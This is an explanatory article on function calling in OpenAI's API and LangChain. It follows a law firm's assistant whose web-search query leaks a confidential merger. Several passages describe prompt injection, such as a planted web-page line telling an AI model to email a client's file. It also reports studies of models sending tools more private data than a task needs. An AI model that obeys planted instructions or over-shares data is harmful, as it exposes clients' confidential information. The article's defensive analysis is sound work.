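# Function calling and tool integrations: how AI models act on external systems and where the data goes

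## What a tool call is and what data it moves

Function calling, also known as tool calling, is a technique for connecting a large language model to other software. The model writes a structured request, such as a web search or database lookup, and a separate program carries it out and returns the result. OpenAI released the feature to developers in June 2023, and AI assistants now use it to search the web, read company files and send email. Every request moves data from one system to another, and the model often writes that data as it makes the request.

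### Choosing, filling in and executing

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write "I have emailed Anna" when no email has been sent. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of an early tool system, states that a model by itself can only "emit text" and that another process has to follow any instructions in that text.

Getting from text to an action takes three steps. The model chooses a tool, which is outside functionality that a developer has described to it. It then fills in the arguments, which are the inputs the tool needs. Finally, a program executes the call. The tool call is the model's output, which *Function calling using LLMs* (Prakash, 2025) describes as a data structure that names a function and supplies its inputs. Ordinary code then reads this structure and acts on it.

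The application, the program that connects the user, the model and the tools, supplies the list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and usually a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. Strictly speaking, a "function" is a tool with a schema. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the company inserts these definitions into the instructions at the start of the model's input, so the model reads them as text. The model doesn't see the code behind the tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* notes that the company's model, Claude, receives only the schema and whatever result comes back.

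Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." A separate program executes the call, usually the customer's own application. Some tools, including web search, are hosted tools, meaning Anthropic's servers execute the call and the customer's code only turns the tool on and reads the result.

One call is rarely enough, so the application runs an agent loop. It sends a request, runs any tool the model's output calls for, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, until the model returns an answer without another tool call. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an AI agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps the loop going. With hosted tools, the loop can repeat several times on the provider's servers before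 the customer's application receives anything.

### A law firm's assistant

Suppose a law firm in Munich gives its staff an assistant with three tools. `search_clients` looks up records in the firm's client database, `web_search` sends a query to a search company, and `send_email` sends a message through the firm's mail service. A lawyer asks the assistant to check whether the merger of a client, Keller GmbH, is in the news, and to email Anna a summary. The merger is confidential. Keller's record names the other company, Lindner AG, and gives the planned signing date.

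The loop might run like this:

1. The application sends the AI provider the lawyer's request and the descriptions of the three tools. The model returns a call to `search_clients` with the argument "Keller GmbH".
2. The application looks up the record and sends it to the provider, along with everything from the first step. The model returns a call to `web_search` with the query "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger".
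3. The application passes the query to the search company and sends the results to the provider, again with all that came before. The model returns a call to `send_email` with an address, a subject line and a summary.
4. The application hands the message to the mail service and reports back to the provider. The model writes a short confirmation for the lawyer.

| Party | What it receives |
|---|---|
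| AI provider | The request, the tool descriptions, Keller's full record, the query, the search results and the email |
| Client database | The name "Keller GmbH" and the fact that someone looked it up |
| Search company | "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger", and the account or network address behind the query |
| Mail service | The recipient's address and the text of the summary |

The model provider receives nearly all the data, because each result passes through the model before the next step. For example, it receives the signing date, even though the task doesn't require it. The application could have removed unneeded fields from the record before sending it, but it does this only if a developer thought to build that in.

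The lawyer probably meant a colleague named Anna. But if Keller's record also lists a contact called Anna, the model has two plausible addresses, and the summary will go to whichever one it writes into the argument.

### What the search query gives away

No newspaper has reported the merger, but the search company holds a query that names both companies, contains the word "merger" and came from a law firm. Every program worked as designed, and nobody attacked the assistant.

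Some of this disclosure is unavoidable, since a search for news about Keller has to name Keller. The rest is over-sharing, which means sending a tool more than it needs for the task. The query "Keller GmbH news" would probably have turned up the same articles, and the model could have picked out any mention of a merger afterwards. Over-sharing appears to be common. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested several models on 20 everyday tasks and found at least one unnecessary sensitive item in 81–88% of their tool calls. The sample is small, and one of the models, GPT-4o, was by then over two years old.

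Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied almost exactly the Keller problem in *MosaicLeaks*. They gave research agents questions that required both private company documents and the web, then asked a second model to guess the private facts from the agents' web queries alone. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, named the company in 42.9% of its queries. The second model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of Qwen's runs. The test is deliberately harsh, because the questions push agents to search on the basis of confidential information and the second model sees every query in order. But a search company, or anyone who keeps logs of outgoing traffic, may see the same sequence of queries.

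The same paper shows why trimming each query separately may not be enough. In its example, an agent searches twice for a supermarket's traffic growth in 2020, then runs a search containing the figure 15%. No single query states the secret, but together they suggest that traffic grew by 15%. The paper calls this the mosaic effect. If the Munich assistant searched for "Keller GmbH news" and a minute later for "Lindner AG news", an observer could draw a similar conclusion.

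The text a tool returns poses a separate danger, called prompt injection. This is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes how an attacker plants such text in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. For example, one of the pages about Keller might contain a line telling any AI assistant to email the client's file to a certain address. The model reads that line in the same stream of text as the lawyer's request, and it has an email tool, so it could send the file. Defences against prompt injection would not protect the search query, which left the firm before any web page came back.

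### How ordinary software differs

A programmer could build a news alert for the firm without a language model. Every night the program would take the company name from each client record, send it to a search service and mail the headlines to the lawyer listed in that record. The program would never read the field that mentions the merger, so that information could not reach the search company. Anyone who can read the code could check this, and the firm could describe the data flow in its contracts and records before the program first runs.

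With the assistant, the programmer specifies only that `web_search` accepts a text query. Anything the model has read so far can end up in that query. Anthropic tells developers they can connect a tool much like any other typed interface, except that the caller is "a language model choosing which function to call based on the conversation".

Firms accept this because it means they don't have to foresee every request. The lawyer's request, for example, took one sentence and no new code. Prakash compares function calling with rules engines, older business software that follows explicit if-then rules, and observes that the rules' interactions become hard to predict as the rules multiply. A language model can respond to intent and context, which a fixed rule set cannot do, though Prakash concedes that the model's decisions are neither fully transparent nor deterministic.

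People also leak secrets through search boxes. A lawyer who typed "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger" into a search engine would disclose just as much, but would at least see the words before pressing enter and could be expected to know that the merger was secret.

Developers can take some of these choices away from the model. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. In its example, a refund function has no order-number field because the application adds the number. The Munich firm could likewise remove the address field from `send_email` and have its own code look up the right Anna's address. Developers can also fix the list of tools. Prakash's sample shopping assistant can call only three functions, which limits what it can do and makes it easier to secure. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for publishing tools to AI applications,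 an assistant can instead find out at run time which tools a server offers.

### Four questions about control

Whether an organisation controls its data in such a system depends on four questions, which need an answer for each transfer:

1. Who receives the data?
2. What is sent?
3. Where is it handled, and under whose terms?
4. Who could have seen the transfer or stopped it?

For the Keller query, the firm settled the first question when it chose which search company to connect, although the model decided whether to use it. The model alone settled the second. The third and fourth depend on who executes the call. If the firm's application runs the search, the firm's contract with the search company applies, and a developer can add a step that logs the query or holds it for approval. If `web_search` is a hosted tool, the provider makes the call under its own arrangements, and the firm's application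 usually receives the query only after the search is over.

In the email example, by contrast, the model may choose the recipient as well as the content. This makes it harder to apply European data protection law, which gives organisations duties towards the people whose data they pass on.

A single label such as "confidential" cannot replace the four questions, because the same sentence may be proper in one place and a breach in another. For example, Anna is allowed to know about the merger, but the search company is not. Lahjouji and Colaco connect this with contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by its context, the roles of sender and recipient, and the norms that govern the exchange. Their survey also explains that checking the assistant's final answer is not enough, because data leaves through queries, arguments and intermediate results. A recipient can also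 be "honest but curious", following the rules while learning more than it should. Users see fewer of an agent's steps as it takes more of them by itself.

### Origins, 2022 to March 2023

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of tool calling, developed at the Israeli company AI21 Labs. A neural network called a router sends each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database, and extracts the inputs that the module needs. The paper lists proprietary information, "such as the client roster in a company's database", among the things a language model lacks. It also shows that extracting the inputs can fail even when the module works. After training on one-digit sums, the system solved additions of up to nine digits, because the calculator did the arithmetic. When it was trained on numerals and tested on numbers written as words, accuracy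 fell to about 16% because the calculator received the wrong inputs.

Next, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a Google model to work in a loop of writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. In a text-based game of household chores, the model completed 71% of tasks with their best prompts, and 45% with the best prompts that left out the thoughts. The researchers warned that a model connected to outside systems could look up private information or take harmful actions, and they limited their own experiments to Wikipedia and a mock shop where the model could not buy anything.

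Both systems depended on people to show the model when a tool was appropriate, through training examples or prompts. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, published in February of that year, had a model work this out largely from its own predictions. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and the researchers executed them and kept those that satisfied

$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

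Here $L^+$ measures how badly the model predicts the following words when it sees the call and its result. $L^-$ is the lower of the same measure with no call and with the call but no result, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Training on the calls that passed the filter taught the model when to use a tool and what to send it. In use, text generation pauses at each call while a program fetches the answer. The filter selects calls that make the next words easier to predict, and it does not account for what a call reveals to whoever runs the tool.

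On 23 March 2023 OpenAI brought tool calling to the public with ChatGPT plugins. The first came from companies such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Users picked the plugins for a conversation, ChatGPT put their descriptions in the model's prompt, and the model decided when to call them and what to send. Testers had already found ways to use plugins to inject prompts, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information sent to them. As one precaution, OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin, which searched through Microsoft's Bing, to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms. This limit guards against unwanted write actions, which are tool calls that change, send or delete something. It would still have allowed a search for "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger", which only reads.

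## OpenAI's function calling, from 2023 to now

On 13 June 2023, less than three months after launching ChatGPT plugins, OpenAI gave developers a way to build tool calls into their own programs. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced two models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. OpenAI had fine-tuned both, or trained them further, to detect when a request needed a function and to answer with JSON, a text format for structured data, that matched the function's definition.

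Developers defined functions in a new setting, `functions`, and could use another new setting, `function_call`, to make the model call a particular one. In one of OpenAI's examples, the request "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" becomes a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body.

Two database examples in the same announcement give the model very different amounts of control. `get_customers_by_revenue` accepts a start date, an end date and a limit, so the model can only request a ranking of customers. `sql_query` accepts any string, so the model writes the whole query and can read whatever the function's database account can read.

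The programmer Simon Willison wrote the same day that "your code executes the function", and described the feature as the ReAct loop with models fine-tuned to run it. Earlier models could already call functions to some extent, but they often invented tools they didn't have. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, warned that fine-tuning would make models much more usable as agents, including for harmful goals.

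OpenAI warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could make the model take unintended actions, and mentioned a working demonstration. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before the program sends an email, posts online or buys something. Relying only on trusted tools is hard with a web search, which brings in pages that nobody at the firm has checked. Asking the user first would catch the Munich assistant's email but would probably miss the search query, because few people think of a search as an action with consequences.

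### The Munich assistant, message by message

In OpenAI's current format, the law firm's application starts by sending OpenAI the lawyer's request, the firm's standing instructions (which list staff email addresses) and the definitions of the three tools. The definition of `web_search` might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "web_search",
  "description": "Search the web for news about a company.",
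  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"query": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["query"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The other two follow the same pattern: `search_clients` takes a `name`, and `send_email` takes `to`, `subject` and `body`. OpenAI already learns from this first message that Keller is planning a merger, because the lawyer's request mentions it. The model returns a call:

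```json
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_1",
 "name": "search_clients",
 "arguments": "{\"name\": \"Keller GmbH\"}"}
```

The application reads the arguments and looks up the name. If the firm runs its own database, nothing leaves the building at this point. Then the application sends the result to OpenAI, with the same `call_id` so that the model can match it to the call:

```json
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1",
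 "output": "{\"client\": \"Keller GmbH\",
   \"matter\": \"Merger with Lindner AG\",
   \"signing\": \"2027-02-12\",
   \"contact\": \"Anna Vogt, vogt@keller.example\"}"}
```

This message exposes more data than any other because it contains the full record. OpenAI lets developers choose the format of a result, so the application could have returned only the client's name.

The model now decides again, and this time it has read the record:

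```json
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_2",
 "name": "web_search",
 "arguments": "{\"query\": \"Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger\"}"}
```

At this point OpenAI and the firm's application have the query, but the search company doesn't. The application could log the query, check it against a list of confidential names or throw it away, but a developer has to write that step. OpenAI's sample code matches the function's name and passes the arguments straight on.

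If the application runs the search, the query goes to the search company and the headlines go to OpenAI in another `function_call_output`. Any instruction that an attacker has planted in a result enters the conversation here. The model then returns its third call:

```json
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_3",
 "name": "send_email",
 "arguments": "{\"to\": \"anna.brandt@firm.example\",
   \"subject\": \"Keller GmbH in the news\",
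   \"body\": \"No reports of the Lindner merger so far.\"}"}
```

The mail service receives the address and the text. The application reports to OpenAI that the message was sent, and the model answers the lawyer in ordinary prose. The loop ends because that answer contains no further call.

A model can return several calls at once, and OpenAI tells developers to assume that it will, so code that inspects only the first call would miss the others. Developers can turn off multiple simultaneous calls with the `parallel_tool_calls` setting.

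The application can either resend the whole conversation each time or let OpenAI store the responses and refer to the last one by its ID. Storing the responses sends less text over the network but leaves a copy with OpenAI. If the application resends everything, it also has to return the model's reasoning, which arrives encrypted. The firm's log would then show which functions the model called and with which arguments, but because of the encryption it might not show why.

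### Definitions and tool choice

OpenAI's servers rewrite the tool definitions in a syntax the model learned in training, then insert them into the system message, which contains the model's instructions. The definitions make this message longer, and OpenAI bills them as input tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. The company suggests starting each turn with fewer than 20 functions, partly because models choose more accurately from a short list.

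OpenAI (2025) published the syntax for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models. It resembles TypeScript, a programming language, and the Munich search tool would look roughly like this:

```
// Search the web for news about a company.
type web_search = (_: {
  query: string,
}) => any;
```

A gpt-oss model calls a function by writing a message that names the function as the recipient, gives the arguments and ends with a special marker. The software running the model stops generating text when it reaches that marker. After a program runs the function, the result enters the conversation as a new message under the tool's name.

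The format also ranks messages in case their instructions conflict. System instructions come first, then the developer's, the user's and the model's own, with tool results last. If a web page contains an instruction to email a client file, the assistant should therefore follow the lawyer's request instead. But the model learned this ranking in training, and the format can't enforce it.

The same applies to anything a developer writes in a description. The firm could add "Never include names from client files" to the definition of `web_search`, and the model would probably comply most of the time, but the instruction wouldn't guarantee it.

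A setting called `tool_choice` gives the application firmer control over whether the model calls a tool:

| Setting | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| `auto` (the default) | Call no function, one or several |
| `required` | Call at least one |
| A named function | Call exactly that one |
| `allowed_tools` | Choose only from a subset of the listed tools |
| `none` | Call nothing |

The firm could use `allowed_tools` to block web searches once the model has read a client record. The query then couldn't name Lindner, because the model wouldn't know the name when it searched. The query could still contain the word "merger", which came from the lawyer, because no `tool_choice` setting restricts the content of the arguments.

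### Strict mode and what it can't check

In 2023, models usually produced arguments that fit the schema, but they weren't guaranteed to. OpenAI's strict mode, which the `web_search` definition above turns on, guarantees that they do by limiting what the model can write.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Strict mode rules out the tokens that would break the schema, a technique known as constrained decoding. Suppose the model has written the text $x$ so far, and $A(x)$ is the set of tokens that could still lead to valid arguments. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t \mid x)$, the constrained probability is

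$$p'(t \mid x) = \frac{p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in A(x)} p(u \mid x)} \quad \text{for } t \text{ in } A(x),$$

and zero for every other token.

In a call to `web_search`, the model has to write the field name `query`, because the schema requires that field and forbids others. The value only has to be a string, so the model can use nearly any token in the text that the search company will read. "Keller GmbH news" and "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger" are both valid.

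Tests on small open models show that valid output can still be wrong. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), constrained decoding raised five models' rates of valid output from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also measured whether the calls were correct. For a Llama and a Mistral model that already wrote valid calls, the schema improved accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised validity by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the remaining problem "wrong answer, valid schema". Larger commercial models presumably make fewer formatting mistakes, so strict mode would have less to correct.

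A tighter schema helps when the developer can list the acceptable values. If `web_search` took a company from a fixed list of clients and the application added the word "news", the model could not write Lindner's name unless Lindner was on the list, but it could still pick the wrong client. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) found errors of this kind, where the schema permitted a value that differed from the test's reference answer.

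Schemas can also lead the model to over-share. Strict mode requires the model to fill in every field, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow `null` as a value. If the firm's search tool had a field called `reason` and the developer forgot to allow `null`, the model would have to give a reason for the search, and it would probably mention the merger.

The schema can also contain sensitive information, such as a fixed list of client names. For fine-tuned models, OpenAI caches schemas and excludes them from zero data retention, an arrangement under which it otherwise doesn't keep a customer's data.

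Developers may not notice whether strict mode is on. In OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, it is off unless they turn it on. The newer Responses API tries to convert each schema to strict form and falls back to best effort if it can't.

### How models learn to call tools

OpenAI revealed little about the fine-tuning in its 2023 announcement. *Occamy-1.0* (Accio Team, 2026) describes a recent version of the process in more detail. The team started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that could already write code and call tools, and trained it for long office tasks such as updating customer records.

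In the first stage, the model learned to imitate recorded runs that had passed the team's checks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks in simulated workplaces with working tools, and a grader scored each finished attempt. This kind of training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. It adjusts the model only on text the model wrote, such as its tool calls, and uses the tools' results only as context.

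Each task came with a request, a starting state, a set of tools and grading rules that the model couldn't see. The team ran a correct solution to prove the task was possible, and some bad ones to check that the grader marked them down. Every grading rule had to follow from the request. This is fair to the model, but the grader would penalize revealing Lindner's name only if the request had implied such a penalty. A grader that checked only the lawyer's summary would give full marks to the query with both names. Toolformer's filter for useful calls also didn't consider what a call revealed.

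A model can also stop calling tools reliably after it is specialised for another task. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) compared Qwen3-32B with a version specialised in mathematical proofs. On simple calls to Python functions, the original scored 95.75% and the specialist 10.75%. The paper's smallest retraining run, on tool-use data from the proof language Lean, raised the specialist's score to 93.5%.

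Retraining also made the model more likely to call functions unnecessarily. When none of the available functions suited the request, the original model correctly made no call 80% of the time, but the retrained one did so only 21.67% of the time. In a real application, each unnecessary call would send data somewhere. Longer retraining reversed some of this decline, but the largest run still reached only 67%, and by then the model had lost almost all its ability to handle conversations with several steps.

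### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

These percentages come from the benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compares how well models call tools. For most single calls, the benchmark's software turns the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the code, and compares the function name and arguments with a reference answer, without executing the call. This lets the test cover thousands of functions without anyone having to build the services behind them.

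The current version, BFCL v4, has 4,441 prompts in three groups that run offline, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). The researchers wrote one group, and users contributed another. Both test whether a model can pick the right function, make several calls at once, and make no call when no function fits. The third group consists of conversations with simulated services that remember earlier actions. Some of these conversations withhold a function or information that the model needs. Version 4 also tests web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

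*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad comparison, tested 14 models on 309 of the single-turn prompts. With ordinary JSON calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 86.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 72.2%, well below the 81.9% scored by the company's GPT-4o from 2024. The margins of error are four to five points. The comparison is too early to include GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

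The scoring ignores capital letters and punctuation but otherwise expects the reference answer, so it can count a sensible argument in different words as a mistake. The small differences at the top of this ranking are probably little help in choosing a model, and it would be odd to conclude from them that GPT-4o is the better agent.

Models differ more clearly on longer tasks. Qwen3-32B scored 95.75% on simple Python calls, but only 63.5% on the ordinary conversations and 38.5% on those with a missing piece of information. The last score matters for the Munich email, because a model that doesn't know which Anna the lawyer means should ask instead of guessing. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that the larger Qwen3-235B scored 46.5% on the web search tests. Both are open models, well behind the best commercial ones of late 2026.

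The benchmark compares calls with reference answers and does not separately score what the arguments reveal, so even a perfect score would not show that a model protects private information. ToolMinimize measured disclosure directly and found that most calls revealed information unnecessarily.

### From the customer's code to OpenAI's servers

In 2023, every function call went through the customer's own code before it had any effect. OpenAI still offers that arrangement, but since 2025 it has added others in which its own servers carry out more of the steps.

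| Feature | Who executes the call | Does the customer's code see it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling (2023) | The customer's application | Yes |
| Hosted web search (2025) | OpenAI | No |
| Remote MCP server (2025) | OpenAI passes it to the server's operator | Only if the developer requires approval |
| Hosted tool search (2026) | OpenAI finds the tool, and the customer's application runs any function it finds | It sees the function call, but not the search for the tool |
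| Programmatic tool calling (2026) | OpenAI runs the model's script, and the customer's application runs its own functions | Yes, for its own functions |

OpenAI introduced hosted tools with the Responses API in March 2025. The API launched with three, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils Responses API, open source Agents SDK*: web search, search through uploaded files, and computer use, in which a model operates software through the screen. Developers could combine several in a single request.

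For the Munich firm, switching to the hosted search would take one line. In place of the long definition of `web_search`, the developer writes:

```json
{"type": "web_search"}
```

The name stays the same, but OpenAI now executes the search. The Munich example no longer needs its second round trip, and the query no longer waits in the firm's application. Developers can mix hosted tools with their own functions, so calls to `search_clients` and `send_email` would still come back to the firm.

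Developers can use the newer API without using hosted tools. However, the API is becoming hard to avoid, since GPT-6 Astra requires it for tool calling. A developer who moves an old application to the API to get a better model can then add hosted search with one line of code.

#### Tool search

With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to handle long tool lists. The application marks some tools as deferred, and the model at first sees only a short description of them. A group of functions can appear as just a name and a summary until the model looks inside the group, according to OpenAI's *Tool search*. In OpenAI's test on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, this cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy, according to Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI*.

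In the hosted version, OpenAI's servers search the tools that the application listed in its request, so the customer still decides which functions are available. The customer's code still runs them. OpenAI receives the full text of a deferred definition at the start and only delays showing it to the model.

In the other version, the application searches for tools. The model describes what it needs, and the application can return tools that weren't in the original request. OpenAI advises developers to check the definitions of these tools carefully and offer only trusted ones.

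The description can also expose data. In OpenAI's example, the model writes "Find the shipping ETA tool for order_42", although finding a shipping tool doesn't require an order number. The customer's code receives this text first, so the number goes no further unless the application forwards it to an outside catalogue. The Munich assistant could similarly request a tool to find news about the Keller and Lindner merger.

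#### Programmatic tool calling

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with programmatic tool calling, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The model writes a short JavaScript program that makes many calls, rather than requesting them one at a time and reading each result before requesting the next. If a partner at the Munich firm asked which of its 200 clients were in the news this week, the program could search for each name, discard the empty results and return a short list.

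According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, OpenAI runs the program in an isolated environment with no direct network access, so the program can reach the outside world only through tools the customer has enabled. When the program needs one of the customer's functions, it pauses and sends the call to the customer's application, which executes it and returns the result. The `allowed_callers` setting determines whether the model can call a tool directly, from a program, or both.

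If `web_search` was the firm's own function, the firm's code would therefore still receive all 200 searches before the search company did. The results would go to OpenAI's environment, and the model might read only the final list. This would save tokens, but OpenAI would receive the same data.

One advantage for the firm is that the program's source code comes back with its first calls, so the application can inspect it before running any searches. A reader can see whether the program takes only the company name from each record, much as they could with the hand-written news alert. But the model writes a new program for each task, and few firms will have someone available to read each one.

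OpenAI recommends direct calls for write actions and anything that needs approval, because direct calls make it clearer what the user has and hasn't authorised. It also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even those from a program OpenAI is running.

Patel and colleagues found that calling tools through code often makes newer models more accurate. On their BFCL prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, and 11 of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, because it wrote line breaks incorrectly and its longer scripts crashed. The researchers ran the scripts on their own system, using stand-in functions that returned only the arguments they received. The results therefore show that the models can write the right calls, but the researchers did not test how well the models handle the data that comes back.

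#### The Agents API

OpenAI has since begun to run the agent loop as well. In the Agents API, in public beta by October 2026, the customer configures an agent and OpenAI's servers run the loop, alternating between model calls and tool calls. Calls to the customer's functions still go to the customer's application. Programmatic tool calling is on by default.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added computer use to this service, in a browser that OpenAI hosts (OpenAI, 2026). The customer's application approves access to websites and handles signing in, so the Munich firm could stop the agent from opening a particular search engine. But once the firm had approved the site, the agent could type "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger" into the search box without calling any of the firm's functions.

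## LangChain and the loop that runs tool calls automatically

A company that wants to run the agent loop itself can use LangChain, an open-source framework that supplies a ready-made loop and connects it to many models and tools. The programmer Harrison Chase released it on 24 October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. *LangChain's Second Birthday* (Chase, 2024) gives the framework's original tagline as "connect LLMs to external sources of computation and data".

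Each AI provider has its own format for requests and tool calls. LangChain translates between them, so a developer can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic by changing the model's name in one line. For the Munich firm, that line determines which company receives Keller's record. LangChain worked with about three model providers at launch. By October 2024 it had over 700 integrations (ready-made connections to outside services), including connections to more than 70 model providers.

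### The loop in ten lines

The company behind the framework, also called LangChain, defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete". In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```
conversation = [instructions, user's request]
repeat:
    reply = model(conversation, tool definitions)
    add reply to conversation
    if reply contains no tool calls:
        return reply to the user
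    for each call in reply:
        tool = the listed tool with that name
        result = run tool with the call's arguments
        add result to conversation
```

The line of code that runs the tool has no condition. When the model writes "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger", the framework passes those words to the firm's search function, which sends them to the search company. Nobody at the firm sees the query first unless a developer has added a review step.

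If the model keeps calling tools, LangChain's current version stops the loop after 9,999 steps, enough for thousands of searches. The company advises developers to set a lower limit for agents in real use.

### From parsed text to function calls

The first LangChain agents predate function calling and followed ReAct, a method that alternates thoughts and actions. The prompt told the model to write a tool's name after the label "Action:" and the input after "Action Input:". LangChain's code searched the model's text for those labels, ran the tool and added the result after "Observation:". It also made the model stop writing at that word, because the model might otherwise make up the result.

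This broke easily. If the model left out a label or put the tool's name in a full sentence, the code found no action and the run could fail. These agents also passed each tool a single piece of text, so a developer whose tool needed an address, a subject and a body had to write code to separate them.

With function calling, the provider returns the tool's name and arguments in separate fields, which LangChain reads directly, so fewer calls fail. But the logs can be harder to check. In the old format, the model's stated reason for a search appeared beside the search, while OpenAI's reasoning models may return their reasoning only in encrypted form.

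### The current version and its middleware

Chase (2025) writes in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* that by the summer of 2023, developers were complaining about hidden prompts and a lack of control. The features that helped them get started quickly with LangChain got in the way when they tried to customise them. The company released a lower-level framework, LangGraph, in early 2024 and rebuilt LangChain on top of it for version 1.0, which came out on 20 October 2025. By then LangChain had 80 million downloads a month.

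Developers now build an agent with a function called `create_agent`. The Munich assistant would need little more than this:

```python
agent = create_agent(
    model="openai:gpt-6.1-sol",
    tools=[search_clients, web_search, send_email],
    system_prompt="You assist the lawyers of a Munich firm.",
)
```

The three tools are ordinary Python functions. LangChain turns each function's name, description and parameters into a definition for the model and runs the function when the model calls it.

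Version 1.0 also introduced middleware, which is code that runs before, after or around a step of the loop. The firm could write a piece that blocks searches containing a confidential name:

```python
@wrap_tool_call
def check_query(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] == "web_search":
        if "lindner" in call["args"]["query"].lower():
            return ToolMessage("Search blocked: confidential name.",
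                               tool_call_id=call["id"])
    return handler(request)
```

The last line runs the tool, so a blocked search never leaves the firm's application. The model receives the error message and can try a narrower query. The check would miss a misspelling of Lindner, and it would also let "Keller GmbH merger" through.

LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* lists 22 ready-made pieces of middleware that work with any provider. Some would protect the firm less than their names suggest. By default, the one that detects personal data checks only the user's messages, not the model's output or the tools' results. Keller's record is a tool result, so it would go to the AI provider unchecked. The built-in detectors also look only for email addresses, credit card numbers, and web and network addresses, so the firm would have to write its own detector for client names.

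Another piece pauses the agent for human approval, but only for the tools the developer names. In LangChain's example, the agent needs approval to send an email but not to read one. If the Munich firm followed the same pattern, a lawyer would see the message to Anna before it went out, but the agent would send the search query without approval.

Automatic retries can also repeat an action that already succeeded. LangChain's retry middleware retries a failed call up to twice, and it covers every tool unless the developer names specific ones. If the mail service sends Anna a summary but the confirmation is lost each time, she could receive the same email three times.

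### From four recipients to seven

In the original example, data went to the AI provider, the client database, the search company and the mail service. LangChain's code runs inside the firm's application, so `create_agent` adds no recipients by itself, though its optional features can add several.

| Feature | Who else receives data | What they receive | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made integration | The company running the connected service | Queries or documents | No |
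| Tracing with LangSmith | LangChain | Every step of the run, unless the developer hides parts | No |
| Model fallback | A second AI provider | The conversation so far | No |
| A helper model that writes summaries, selects tools or blocks risky calls | The helper model's provider | Some or all of the conversation | No |
| Saved conversations | Whoever runs the storage | The conversation history | Only on LangChain's own hosting service |

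If the firm turned on tracing and added a fallback provider and a helper model from a third provider, the number of recipients would rise from four to seven. A ready-made search integration wouldn't change the count, because the firm already uses a search company.

Model fallback sends the request to another model when the main one fails. In LangChain's example, the application tries a smaller OpenAI model and then one from Anthropic. During an OpenAI outage, the application could therefore send Keller's record to Anthropic without the lawyer noticing. Developers can also use fallback when a model refuses a request, in which case a second company receives the refused text.

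### Tracing with LangSmith

LangSmith is LangChain's commercial service for finding out what an agent did and why it went wrong. It records a trace of every step from the user's request to the final answer, including all tool calls. The sample agent in LangChain's *LangSmith Observability* can search the web and send email, much like the Munich assistant. A full trace of the Keller request would contain the client record, the planned signing date, the search query and the email, which is more than any recipient other than the AI provider would get.

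To turn tracing on, the firm needs an account, a key and a few settings on the computer that runs the application, mainly `LANGSMITH_TRACING=true`. LangChain then records all runs without any change to the code, though developers can exempt particular runs. An administrator could therefore add a recipient for the data, and a colleague reviewing the assistant's code would not see it.

Tracing also gives the firm a good chance of finding out about a leak. Without a log, the firm might never learn that Lindner's name had gone to a search company. It can get much of this benefit while disclosing less. LangChain's *Prevent logging of sensitive data in traces* describes ways to hide or mask inputs and outputs before they leave the application, and enterprise customers can also run LangSmith on their own servers.

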